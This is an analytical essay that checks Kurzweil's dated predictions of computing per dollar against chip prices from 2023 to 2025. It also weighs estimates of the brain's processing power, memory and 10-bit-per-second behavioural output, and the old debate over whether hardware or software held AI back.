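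Conventional computers that followed his formula would reach one such limit sooner, the Landauer minimum of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased. The $1,000 computer of 2049, with 10²⁶ calculations a second, would draw at least 300 kilowatts if each calculation erased one bit. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a day and a half of electricity would cost more than the machine. A computer that drew one kilowatt would reach the limit at about 3 × 10²³ calculations a second, which the formula predicts for 2043. To stay on the curve after that, $1,000 computers would have to use more and more power or erase almost no bits.

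## How the dated hardware forecasts turned out

By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 should have bought 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2023. In Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview, he puts the latest machine on his chart, a Google computer, at 130 billion calculations per dollar. That comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ a second for $1,000, about 1/77 of the forecast.

In *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, a TED talk from the same year, Kurzweil also mentioned a new Nvidia chip that performs "half a trillion calculations per second". He must have meant per dollar, because he then said that computing had improved 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, when a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second. The Nvidia figure is equivalent to 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, whereas the formula required 2.3 × 10¹⁶ by then.

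The table adds two chips on sale in late 2025, using Epoch AI's prices and converting its bit-operations to operations on 8-bit numbers.

| Year | Chip | Operations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Times too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google chip, Kurzweil's figure | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 77 |
| 2024 | Nvidia chip, Kurzweil's figure | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 46 |
| 2025 | Google TPU v6e | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 110 |
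| 2025 | Nvidia GB300 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 280 |

Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. At that point, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought the equivalent of 1.75 × 10¹¹ 8-bit operations a second. If that amount kept growing at 49% a year, $1,000 would buy about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the end of 2026, when the formula requires more than 10¹⁷.

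### What the chips cost

Kurzweil's 2023 figure depends on a price he had to estimate. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a critical essay, the data in the appendix of his 2024 book end with Google's TPU v5e. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of the book, notes that customers could only lease these chips.

The TPU v5e has a peak speed of 393 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 197 trillion on 16-bit ones. At 130 billion operations per dollar, it would cost about $3,000 if Kurzweil counted 8-bit operations and $1,500 if he counted 16-bit ones. Both prices are low compared with the rent, which TweakTown's *Google's new Cloud TPU v5p chip for AI training* lists as $1.20 an hour for the v5e. At that rate, $3,000 would pay for about 15 weeks.

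The forecast looks much worse if the price is based on rent. AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* lists a 2018 Google chip that performed 180 trillion operations a second and rented for $6.50 an hour. AI Impacts rated it at about a billion operations a second per dollar, which implies that it counted roughly three years of rent as the price. The same method gives the v5e about 12 billion per dollar and raises the 2023 shortfall from 77-fold to 800-fold. But rent covers more than the chip, so the 77-fold figure is probably the fairer comparison with the price of a computer.

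The Nvidia figure looks high too. Kurzweil didn't name the chip. If it was the GB200, which Epoch AI first lists in the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's price gives about 1.3 × 10¹¹ 8-bit operations a second per dollar, or 2.6 × 10¹¹ 4-bit operations. Kurzweil's half a trillion is about twice the 4-bit figure. He may have assumed a lower price, or a peak speed that the chip reaches only on certain calculations. The apparent fourfold improvement between his 2023 and 2024 figures is therefore weak evidence of how fast computing was getting cheaper.

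### From a curve to a straight line

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that his plot of computing per dollar was not a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and he built the formula to fit its upward bend. In 2024 he called the same trend "roughly straight" in *The Singularity is Nearer* and "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*.

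The newer description fits his data better. According to the book, a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as it did in 1959 and 11,200 times as much as in 2005. These ratios and his figures for 1939 and 2023 give average doubling times for three periods.

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time | Doubling time in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–1959 | 12,000-fold | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
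| 1959–2005 | 140 million-fold | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200-fold | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |

Progress was a little faster after 2005 than before, but the doubling time did not keep shrinking as the formula required. For 2005 to 2023, the formula predicted that computing per dollar would grow 220,000-fold, about 20 times the growth the book reports. This gap accounts for most of the 2023 shortfall. The remaining factor of about four already existed in 2005, and part of it is due to inflation, since the new chart uses 2023 dollars and prices had risen by more than half.

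The new chart also starts in 1939, so it leaves out most of the slow early growth in his 2001 plot, though according to a note under it, the trend goes back at least to the 1880s. It also shows only the best performance per dollar achieved so far.

Even since 1939, the line isn't perfectly straight. The reviewer of the 2024 book fitted a doubling time of 18.4 months to most of the chart but noticed that the line was flat from 1978 to 1988. Nordhaus's much larger set of machines also shows its slowest postwar progress at about that time. Kurzweil told Bessemer that the increase had been the same every year for 80 years, which is true only as a long-run average.

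Kurzweil's 2024 book explains the growth in computing by saying that each advance makes the next one easier to design. That explanation requires only the simplest version of his 2001 model. A straight line on a logarithmic chart gives no reason to keep the model's extra assumptions about spending or network effects.

### When $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶

Kurzweil's figure for 2023, 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second for $1,000, is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ times his figure for 1939. That is 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 1.55 years. Reaching 10¹⁶ takes another 6.3 doublings, so at the same rate $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in about 2033.

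Epoch AI's measured doubling time of 1.7 years gives a date of about 2034, and its confidence interval gives a range of 2032 to 2037. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found doubling times of 2.1 years for graphics processors used in AI and 2.5 years for graphics processors in general, which give 2036 and 2039. Starting from Kurzweil's Nvidia figure instead gives a straight-line date of 2031.

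The delay is much longer for his later milestones. The table starts from 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in 2023 and applies the two main rates to targets he had set for $1,000 of hardware. The 2030 target comes from a timeline of his predictions in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, and assumes a brain estimate of 10¹⁶. The targets for the early 2030s and mid-2040s come from AI Impacts' reconstruction of his 2005 book.

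| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's date | Doubling every 1.55 years | Doubling every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ (one brain) | 2023 | 2033 | 2034 |
| 10¹⁷ | Early 2030s | 2038 | 2039 |
| 10¹⁹ (1,000 brains) | 2030 | 2048 | 2051 |
| 10²⁶ (the human race) | Mid-2040s | 2084 | 2090 |

Replacing the curve with a straight line moves the first milestone by about ten years and the last by about forty. Kurzweil based his 2045 date for the singularity on the last milestone, but *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that his 2024 book makes no numerical forecast of computing per dollar.

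### A falling threshold

Kurzweil has also lowered his estimate of how much computing a brain requires. He used 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2001 and 10¹⁶ in 2005. According to the review of his 2024 book, he now uses 10¹⁴, the figure that Moravec had reached by scaling up the retina. (*Halfway to the Singularity* says he has consistently used 10¹⁶, but this seems to describe only the earlier book.)

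Kurzweil's forecast was for 10¹⁶ calculations a second, but the lower brain estimate of 10¹⁴ almost exactly cancels the shortfall. At 130 billion calculations a second per dollar, 10¹⁴ cost about $770 in 2023, so the forecast appears to have come true if the new estimate is paired with the old date. If he had used 10¹⁴ in 2005, though, his formula would have given a date of about 2017, and the hardware would still have been roughly six years late.

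In 2024 he also began citing a much smaller number. He said in the TED talk that in 1999 he "figured we'd need about a trillion calculations per second" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he told Science Friday that a computer would need that speed to do what human beings can do. He derived his 2029 date from that figure.

He doesn't say whether he means a trillion calculations a second in total or per dollar. A total of 10¹² would be only a hundredth of his new brain estimate, and about $8 worth of the Google chip would supply it. A trillion per dollar makes more sense, because he was reading from a chart of calculations per dollar. On the straight line from 2023, a dollar buys a trillion in about 2028, which fits his remark that progress is on track for 2029. But a threshold per dollar isn't an estimate of what a brain needs, because the total depends on the budget. At that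 rate, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ calculations a second and $1 million would buy 10¹⁸.

Either way, it differs from the brain estimate he published in 2001. Even a trillion per dollar gives a $1,000 computer only a twentieth of the 2 × 10¹⁶ he used then, so his statements about being on schedule in 2024 don't test his earlier hardware forecast.

His growth figures in these interviews are also inconsistent. On Science Friday he cited 135 billion calculations per dollar and a 75 quadrillion-fold increase, but 135 billion is only about 19 quadrillion times the 1939 figure. The 75 quadrillion-fold increase matches the Nvidia chip instead. He also said that the computing available over the internet doubles in speed every year for the same money. At that rate $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2029, but growth on his own chart has never stayed that fast for long.

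### The other forecasts

Moravec's forecast turned out better. In 1998 he expected a computer costing about $1,000 to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second in the 2020s, which is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s by Sandberg and Bostrom's conversion. In 2023 AMD's RX 7600, a graphics card for home computers, cost $270 and had a peak speed of 2.15 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, or about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000. Even with the cost of the rest of the computer included, the forecast came true early in the decade. The later dates he gave in 2008, from 2028 to 2038, were too pessimistic.

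This counts only arithmetic at peak speed, which a graphics card reaches when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once, whereas Moravec's instructions were steps of ordinary programs. Memory is also far behind, since holding the 100 million megabytes he thought a brain needs takes about 3,000 V100 chips.

The supercomputer forecasts were closer still. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010, which turned out to be one to three years too early. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list of November 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, sustained 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on Linpack. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ a year later, and Tianhe-2 passed 2 × 10¹⁶, Kurzweil's original figure, in June 2013.

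| Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998: supercomputer at 10¹⁴ | Within a decade | Reached in June 2005 (BlueGene/L) |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | Reached by 2023, at peak speed |
| Bostrom, 1998: supercomputer at 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | Reached in June 2018 (Summit) |
| Kurzweil, 2001: supercomputer at 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2010 | Reached in June 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2023 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in 2023 |
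| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: 10¹⁸ for $1 million | 2019 or 2042 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ in 2023 |
| Grace, 2015: 10¹⁶ for $100 an hour | 2019 | Reached by 2020, at peak speed |

The outcomes for Sandberg and Bostrom and for Grace assume that a buyer with a larger budget pays the same price per chip. For example, a hundred V100 chips at $10,000 each would have supplied 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2020 for $1 million, well within Grace's budget. The supercomputer forecasts were easier to meet than forecasts for a $1,000 machine because governments could make up for slower progress by spending more.

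### How serious the miss is

*Halfway to the Singularity* treats the 2023 shortfall as a sign that Kurzweil's timetable has failed. It predicts that $1,000 will buy between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2045, and 10¹⁹ at most. The upper limit is reasonable, since the straight line gives about 2 × 10¹⁸, but the expected range looks too low. The doubling time would have to lengthen to 3.5 years for the figure to reach only 10¹⁶ by 2045, and at Epoch AI's prices, Google's TPU v6e was already within about a factor of two of 10¹⁵ per $1,000 in 2025.

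But progress has been that slow before. AI Impacts estimated that computing per dollar was taking 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold in the period up to early 2017. For the better-value hardware in its data (the 95th percentile), computing per dollar doubled every 3.7 years. Specialized AI chips and lower-precision number formats probably explain much of the faster growth in Kurzweil's series, and forecasters can't count on similar gains every decade.

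Piekniewski (2024) argues in *Singularity missed* that Kurzweil's timeline is running at least 23 years late. Kurzweil's chart had a $1,000 computer matching an insect's brain in 2001, yet Piekniewski saw no drone in 2024 that could navigate for miles, find a target and return by itself as a bee does. He concludes that human-like intelligence shouldn't be expected before the late 2040s. But his evidence is about what machines can do, so it doesn't show that the hardware was late. A computer could have had an insect's processing power in 2001 and lacked the software to use it.

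Kurzweil's best defense is that a 77-fold error is small for a forecast of this kind. The formula predicted a four-million-fold improvement between 2000 and 2023, or 22 doublings, and about 16 of them happened. Computing in 2023 reached the level the formula gave for 2017. Someone who in 2005 had assumed a doubling every two years would have expected only a 500-fold improvement by 2023, and Kurzweil's book reports 11,200-fold. Some of his other predictions also came true late. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites volunteers who in 2012 judged 42% of his predictions for 2009 true and 46% false. Many of the false ones had come true by 2020.

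The defense is stronger if the formula's later values count the simpler neural-network calculations. The target for 2023 is then 10¹⁴ ordinary operations a second, and the RX 7600 comes very close, at 8 × 10¹³. On this reading, Kurzweil was right about ordinary computing but overestimated how much computing the simpler calculations would save, since halving the length of the numbers only doubles the speed on the TPU v5e.

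The six-year delay in 2023 would grow for later milestones, because the formula's doubling time keeps shrinking while the measured one does not. By 2030 the formula gives 2.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second for $1,000, and the measured trend gives about 3 × 10¹⁵, roughly a thousandth as much.

The slower rate also weakens Kurzweil's answer to people who think his brain estimate is too low. According to the review, he says in the 2024 book that if 10¹⁴ isn't enough, computers will be able to simulate the proteins in every neuron soon afterward. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a simulation at that level of detail would need 10²⁷ FLOP/s. Going from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁷ takes 43 doublings, which is about 34 years on Kurzweil's curve and 67 on his straight line.

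## Whether brains and computers share a unit of processing

All of these dates assume that brains and computers can be measured on the same scale. A computer's circuits add and multiply, and an engineer can count how many of these operations they perform per second. Neurons send spikes, and someone has to decide how many additions and multiplications a spike is worth. Carlsmith began his investigation thinking that "the brain's FLOP/s" might have a clear, accepted meaning he hadn't come across, but by the end he thought this much less likely.

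Paul Christiano suggested testing any proposed meaning of FLOP/s by applying it to a V100 chip, where it should give the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that the chip performs. An estimate based on counting the chip's transistors fails this test badly. More fundamentally, Piekniewski isn't convinced that what a brain does is computation, and prefers to call it "control".

### Imitation in both directions

In a Foresight Institute post, J. Storrs Hall rates a person doing sums with pencil and paper at about 10⁻² operations a second, or one every 100 seconds. That is about right for multiplication, since the person in Nordhaus's baseline takes 80 seconds to multiply two five-digit numbers. Carlsmith's central estimate is that a computer would need about 10¹⁵ operations a second to imitate the same person's brain. The two ratings differ by 17 orders of magnitude, or 56 doublings. Kurzweil's formula gives a crossing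 date of 1933 for the lower rating and 2020 for the higher one.

Each rating describes how well one kind of machine does the other's work. A person would need 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, to do by hand what a V100 does in one second. The V100 would need ten seconds to do what the brain does in one, and could do it only with the right software. Hall thinks this mismatch explains the optimism of early AI researchers, who could hardly have imagined that a computer that easily solved differential equations was too weak to play with children's blocks.

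Simulating the 6502 processor transistor by transistor took about a million cycles of a modern computer for each cycle of the original chip. Estimates of the brain's processing power likewise measure how much computing a particular sort of machine needs to imitate a brain using a particular method. The brain's own speed, if it has one, could be very different.

A forecaster can accept all this and still estimate when machines will be able to do what people do, using the computing power needed to imitate a brain. The imitation only has to work in one direction, because nobody plans to replace computers with people. It also doesn't matter whether the brain computes or "controls", as long as a computer can produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

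The forecaster still has to say what counts as imitation. Carlsmith separates the computing needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method from the computing needed to perform them in a brain-like way. The second has no single answer, because it depends on how brain-like the method must be. A third definition counts only systems that engineers or a training process could realistically find, so the answer also depends on how hard the software is to create. The first definition suits a hardware forecast best, but data about the brain can show only that some amount of computing is enough. Christiano expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, the computing needed to imitate the brain is close to the minimum needed to perform its tasks.

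Forecasters have inferred more from the computation needed to imitate a brain than it supports. A computer that performs 10²⁶ operations a second could imitate ten billion brains if each requires 10¹⁶ operations a second, but that doesn't make it ten billion times as intelligent as a person. A machine that had just reached the estimate for one brain also wouldn't be equivalent to a person, because it would match people at whatever the brain does best and already be vastly faster at arithmetic.

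### Ten bits a second

The bit, a unit from information theory, applies to both people and machines. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) measured how much information people's behavior carries and found about 10 bits a second.

Their method is to work out how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. For a fast typist the calculation is

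2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English is so predictable that each new letter carries only about one bit of information, compared with the five or six bits it would carry if all the dozens of keys on a keyboard were equally likely. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. How hard they strike the keys isn't counted as information, because it doesn't change the text.

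Typing might be slow only because fingers move slowly, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds. In memory sports, contestants study digits or playing cards and then recall them.

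| Task | Basis of the rate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing between responses in a laboratory | Reaction times | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | Rate of actions | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
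| Reading English | Reading speed | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | Half-second trials | 30–50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Speech sounds | 39 |

Psychologists have made such measurements since the 1950s. In 1952 William Hick found that reaction time rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, this implies that people gain information at a constant rate however many choices they have. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them, and estimated the capacity of cognitive control at 3 to 4 bits a second.

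The figure of 10 is therefore accurate only to an order of magnitude, and it depends on what counts as a different action. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites a rate of 39 bits a second for speech when researchers count sounds, but about 13 when they count words.

The senses take in far more than the 10 bits a second that a person's behavior expresses. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million, because it has a million fibers that each send up to 50 spikes a second at two bits per spike. They call the ratio of sensory input to behavior the "sifting number", and a billion bits a second of input makes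 it 100 million. A single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, can transmit about as much information as the whole person's behavior.

### Objections to the ten-bit figure

The main objection is that the calculation leaves out most of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). He and J. Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second".

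Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, has put a number on the body's share. It took 14 major groups of joints, allowed each ten positions, and updated them ten times a second:

14 × log₂(10) × 10 = 465 bits per second

But this calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely, a mistake Zheng and Meister avoided with the keyboard. A person walking repeats nearly the same movements at every step, so the true figure could be much lower. However, the calculation allows only ten positions per group, and finer control would raise the figure.

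Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that the figure is low because it counts only choices. A skilled cube solver may choose only a few moves a second. Each turn also requires positioning the fingers, adjusting the grip and correcting by touch, but these actions carry out a choice the solver has already made, so they don't add to the rate.

It is less clear whether thought itself is faster than behavior. Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second through an implant, although he founded the implant company Neuralink to get past the slowness of fingers. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get around the limit on conscious thought. Jiang is more cautious, because all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, and considers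 the speed of any inner stream of plans or meanings an open question.

The figure of 10 bits a second measures the brain's output, so it doesn't compete with estimates of the brain's processing power. A system can do a great deal of processing for each bit of output. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 receives about 150,000 numbers for each picture, or 1.2 million bits at eight bits each. It returns one of 1,000 categories, which is at most ten bits, and uses about 10⁹ FLOP, or about 10⁸ FLOP per bit of output. At 10 bits a second, a typist whose brain was equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use 10¹⁴ FLOP per bit.

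A computer could replace the typist with far less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if the only task were copying text. But the typist's brain is also ready to do thousands of other things, and the measurement covers only typing. Zheng and Meister can't explain why the parts of the brain that handle these few bits need so many neurons. They doubt that the neurons are merely noisy or duplicated, since single neurons can be very precise and the brain seems to contain few spares.

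### How much a brain holds

Estimates of human memory differ in the same way. Zheng and Meister multiply 10¹⁴ synapses by five bits each to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, which they round to 50 terabytes. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (the energy limit is named after a different Landauer) estimated in 1986 that a person retains only about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. His figure is for what people remember, while the synapse count gives the most the tissue could store.

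Zheng and Meister also calculated how much information could enter a brain. A person who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. The genome has three billion bases at two bits each, which adds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. The total is less than five gigabytes.

Another estimate uses the size of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as a rough guide to how much a person knows. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge in the Brain* assumes that the everyday things people know roughly balance the parts of the encyclopedia they don't know. In compressed form, the encyclopedia fits on two CDs.

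| Estimate | What it measures | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, one byte per synapse | Tissue | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Zheng and Meister, five bits per synapse | Tissue | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Zheng and Meister, a century of learning plus the genome | Most that could get in | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on two CDs | Contents | about 10¹⁰ |
| Thomas Landauer | Contents | 10⁹ |

The largest and smallest figures differ by a factor of 800,000, or nearly 20 doublings. The intake figure relies on the 10-bit rate, so anything people learn without noticing could raise it. Zheng and Meister respond by citing an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a 40-degree range of orientations instead of 180, but describing that change takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The experiment covers one kind of learning in one part of the brain, and skills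 such as balancing on a bicycle may involve much more information.

The tissue figures are uncertain too, because synapses may not store lasting memories. In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, Cook (2026) lists evidence against the usual view that they do. Most of the small spines that mark connections in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, are replaced every two weeks. Fruit-fly larvae trained to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although metamorphosis breaks down the relevant synapses. Cook proposes that cells store memories through the activity of their genes, but this is speculative.

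### Moving data

The memory estimates affect forecasts because a computer has to fetch stored data before using it. Most computers follow the von Neumann design, in which the processor and memory are separate. To apply a synaptic weight, the processor has to fetch the weight from memory, do the arithmetic and send back any result that must be kept. A synapse stores and applies its weight in the same place.

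Suppose that a computer imitates 10¹⁴ synapses, each with a one-byte weight and one signal a second, and that each signal takes one operation. A V100 would seem to be enough, but only for the arithmetic:

| Resource | Needed | One V100 supplies | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1 |
| Reading weights | 10¹⁴ bytes a second | 10¹² bytes a second | 100 |
| Storing weights | 10¹⁴ bytes | about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes | about 3,000 |

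A chip fetching a new weight for every operation would spend 99% of its time waiting. Going from one chip to 3,000 takes between 11 and 12 doublings. That would delay the crossing by about 20 years if memory got cheaper at the rate Epoch AI found for arithmetic, with the amount per dollar doubling every 1.7 years. AI Impacts tried to account for data movement by rating brains in traversed edges per second. Carlsmith leaves it out of his estimates, though he recognizes that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modeling.

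The delay could be much shorter. A computer running many copies of the same network can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them, which reduces the reading time per copy. The 3,000 chips are needed only to copy the tissue synapse by synapse. If the right software needs to store only what a person knows, five gigabytes, it would fit easily on a single chip.

Engineers are also building "neuromorphic" hardware, which puts memory and processing together as the brain does. Cook says brain-like systems avoid the delay of fetching data from memory, save energy and keep working after losing connections. They are poorly suited to the precise, step-by-step work of ordinary computers, and they are hard to debug. Hardware also influences how people write software. In Hall's view, the weakness of early computers pushed AI researchers toward methods that ran quickly on serial von Neumann machines,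 and much effort went into speeding up programs that weren't yet intelligent.

### Searle's objection

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle objected to a different kind of equivalence, the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to pass back answers that a Chinese speaker would accept, without understanding the questions or the answers.

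Working with pencil and paper, the person in Searle's Chinese room would need about three billion years to get through one second of a program that ran at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Some critics think this makes the example misleading, since people have no reliable intuitions about a process on that scale. Searle's argument doesn't depend on speed, though, so a faster computer wouldn't refute it.

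The objection matters for forecasts about minds, such as a prediction that a simulated brain will be conscious or that a person will survive as a software copy of their brain. It doesn't affect forecasts about what machines can do. Carlsmith defines task performance only by inputs and outputs, leaving out consciousness, moral status and personal identity. Searle's argument also doesn't affect Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, because the judge reads only typed answers, like the people outside Searle's room.

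## Whether brain-level hardware brings brain-level ability

A computer as fast as a brain still needs software, and researchers have disagreed for fifty years about whether hardware or software was holding AI back. John McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. His student Moravec thought it needed faster machines, because in the early 1970s his laboratory's computer couldn't do even simple stereo vision in real time. Kurzweil wanted better hardware and better software. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says that many people accept the hardware forecast and that the software is the controversial part.

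### Moravec's case for hardware

In 1998, Moravec claimed that AI programs improve at the rate at which researchers get access to faster machines. His main evidence was thirty years of computer vision:

| Computer speed (MIPS) | What vision programs could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot |
| 10 | Follow complex gray patches, as cruise missiles do |
| 100 | Follow a road |
| 1,000 | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
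| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

He also attributed AI's slow start to the limited computing power available to its programs. Between 1960 and 1990, general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but AI budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognize speech and drive across the country.

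Chess was the exception. Computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for the publicity, and the best program's rating rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec attributed some of this rise to a few good ideas, but more of it to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

This history is good evidence that slow computers held AI back, but it doesn't show that fast ones were enough. Methods also improved in the 1990s. Moravec noticed that character-reading programs relied on hand-written rules at 10 MIPS and learned from examples at 100 MIPS. Some of his evidence for the 10,000 MIPS row came from programs that did the job in about an hour on 10 MIPS machines, so researchers had written the software before they had the faster machines.

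One of Moravec's examples also shows how little an estimate of the brain's processing power can reveal about a particular task. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer and proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. That took about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions, which a brain would perform in 1.5 seconds at Moravec's estimated rate of 10¹⁴ per second.

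### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) illustrates the software objection with a dog, which would never beat a decent human player at chess however much faster it thought. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) counters that a machine could also develop more powerful mental representations than people have. That may be true, but better representations come from better software or training, so the reply doesn't contradict Walsh's point that speed isn't enough.

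Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves developed the objection in their 2011 essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*. In the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they argued that running existing software faster won't produce the singularity. They thought it would take much better software, and that writing this software required a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to acquire.

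They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and have to keep extending their theories. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their view that breakthroughs come irregularly and don't arrive when predicted. Their main example was the brain. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that researchers find more variation among neurons the closer they look. They thought scanning the brain wouldn't solve the problem, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight.

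In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that his critics had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. He answered the charge that his law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics, which also describe the overall result of many unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behavior of the gas is highly predictable. He argued that individual research projects are likewise unpredictable, while the overall trend in price and performance is smooth.

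The analogy is reasonable for the price of computing, where Kurzweil had a century of data. He had no comparable data for understanding the brain, and it isn't obvious what such data would measure. Allen and Greaves had no measurements either. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides their argument into three ways of getting the software: understanding the brain, duplicating one, or creating an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts concluded that evaluating this claim would require measuring how far each kind of research had to go and how fast it was progressing.

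AI developers have since made most of their progress by the third route, without the understanding that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. They train large neural networks to predict text, then train them further on tasks and on people's judgments of their answers. Allen and Greaves pointed out that the best medical programs of 2011 couldn't infer that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. Ordinary chatbots now make such inferences easily. The complexity brake may still apply to neuroscience, but it hasn't held back AI in the way Allen and Greaves expected.

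### How much information it takes to specify a brain

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks, because it has to fit in the genome. The genome holds six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that it would compress to 50 million bytes. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

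In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist P. Z. Myers called the premise "utterly false". He argued that the genome contains instructions for molecular tools, not a design for the brain. The brain develops as billions of cells use those tools to respond to one another and to their environment, and a programmer who started from the genome would have to simulate all of that development. At Kurzweil's rate of compression, a protein called RHEB comes to about 12 bytes of code, but biologists needed experiments to learn how it interacts with other proteins to regulate cell growth.

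Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He was only answering people who said that the software would need trillions of lines of code. He had also said that reverse-engineering the brain would take two decades, where press reports had him saying one. (*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) also gives his date as 2030.)

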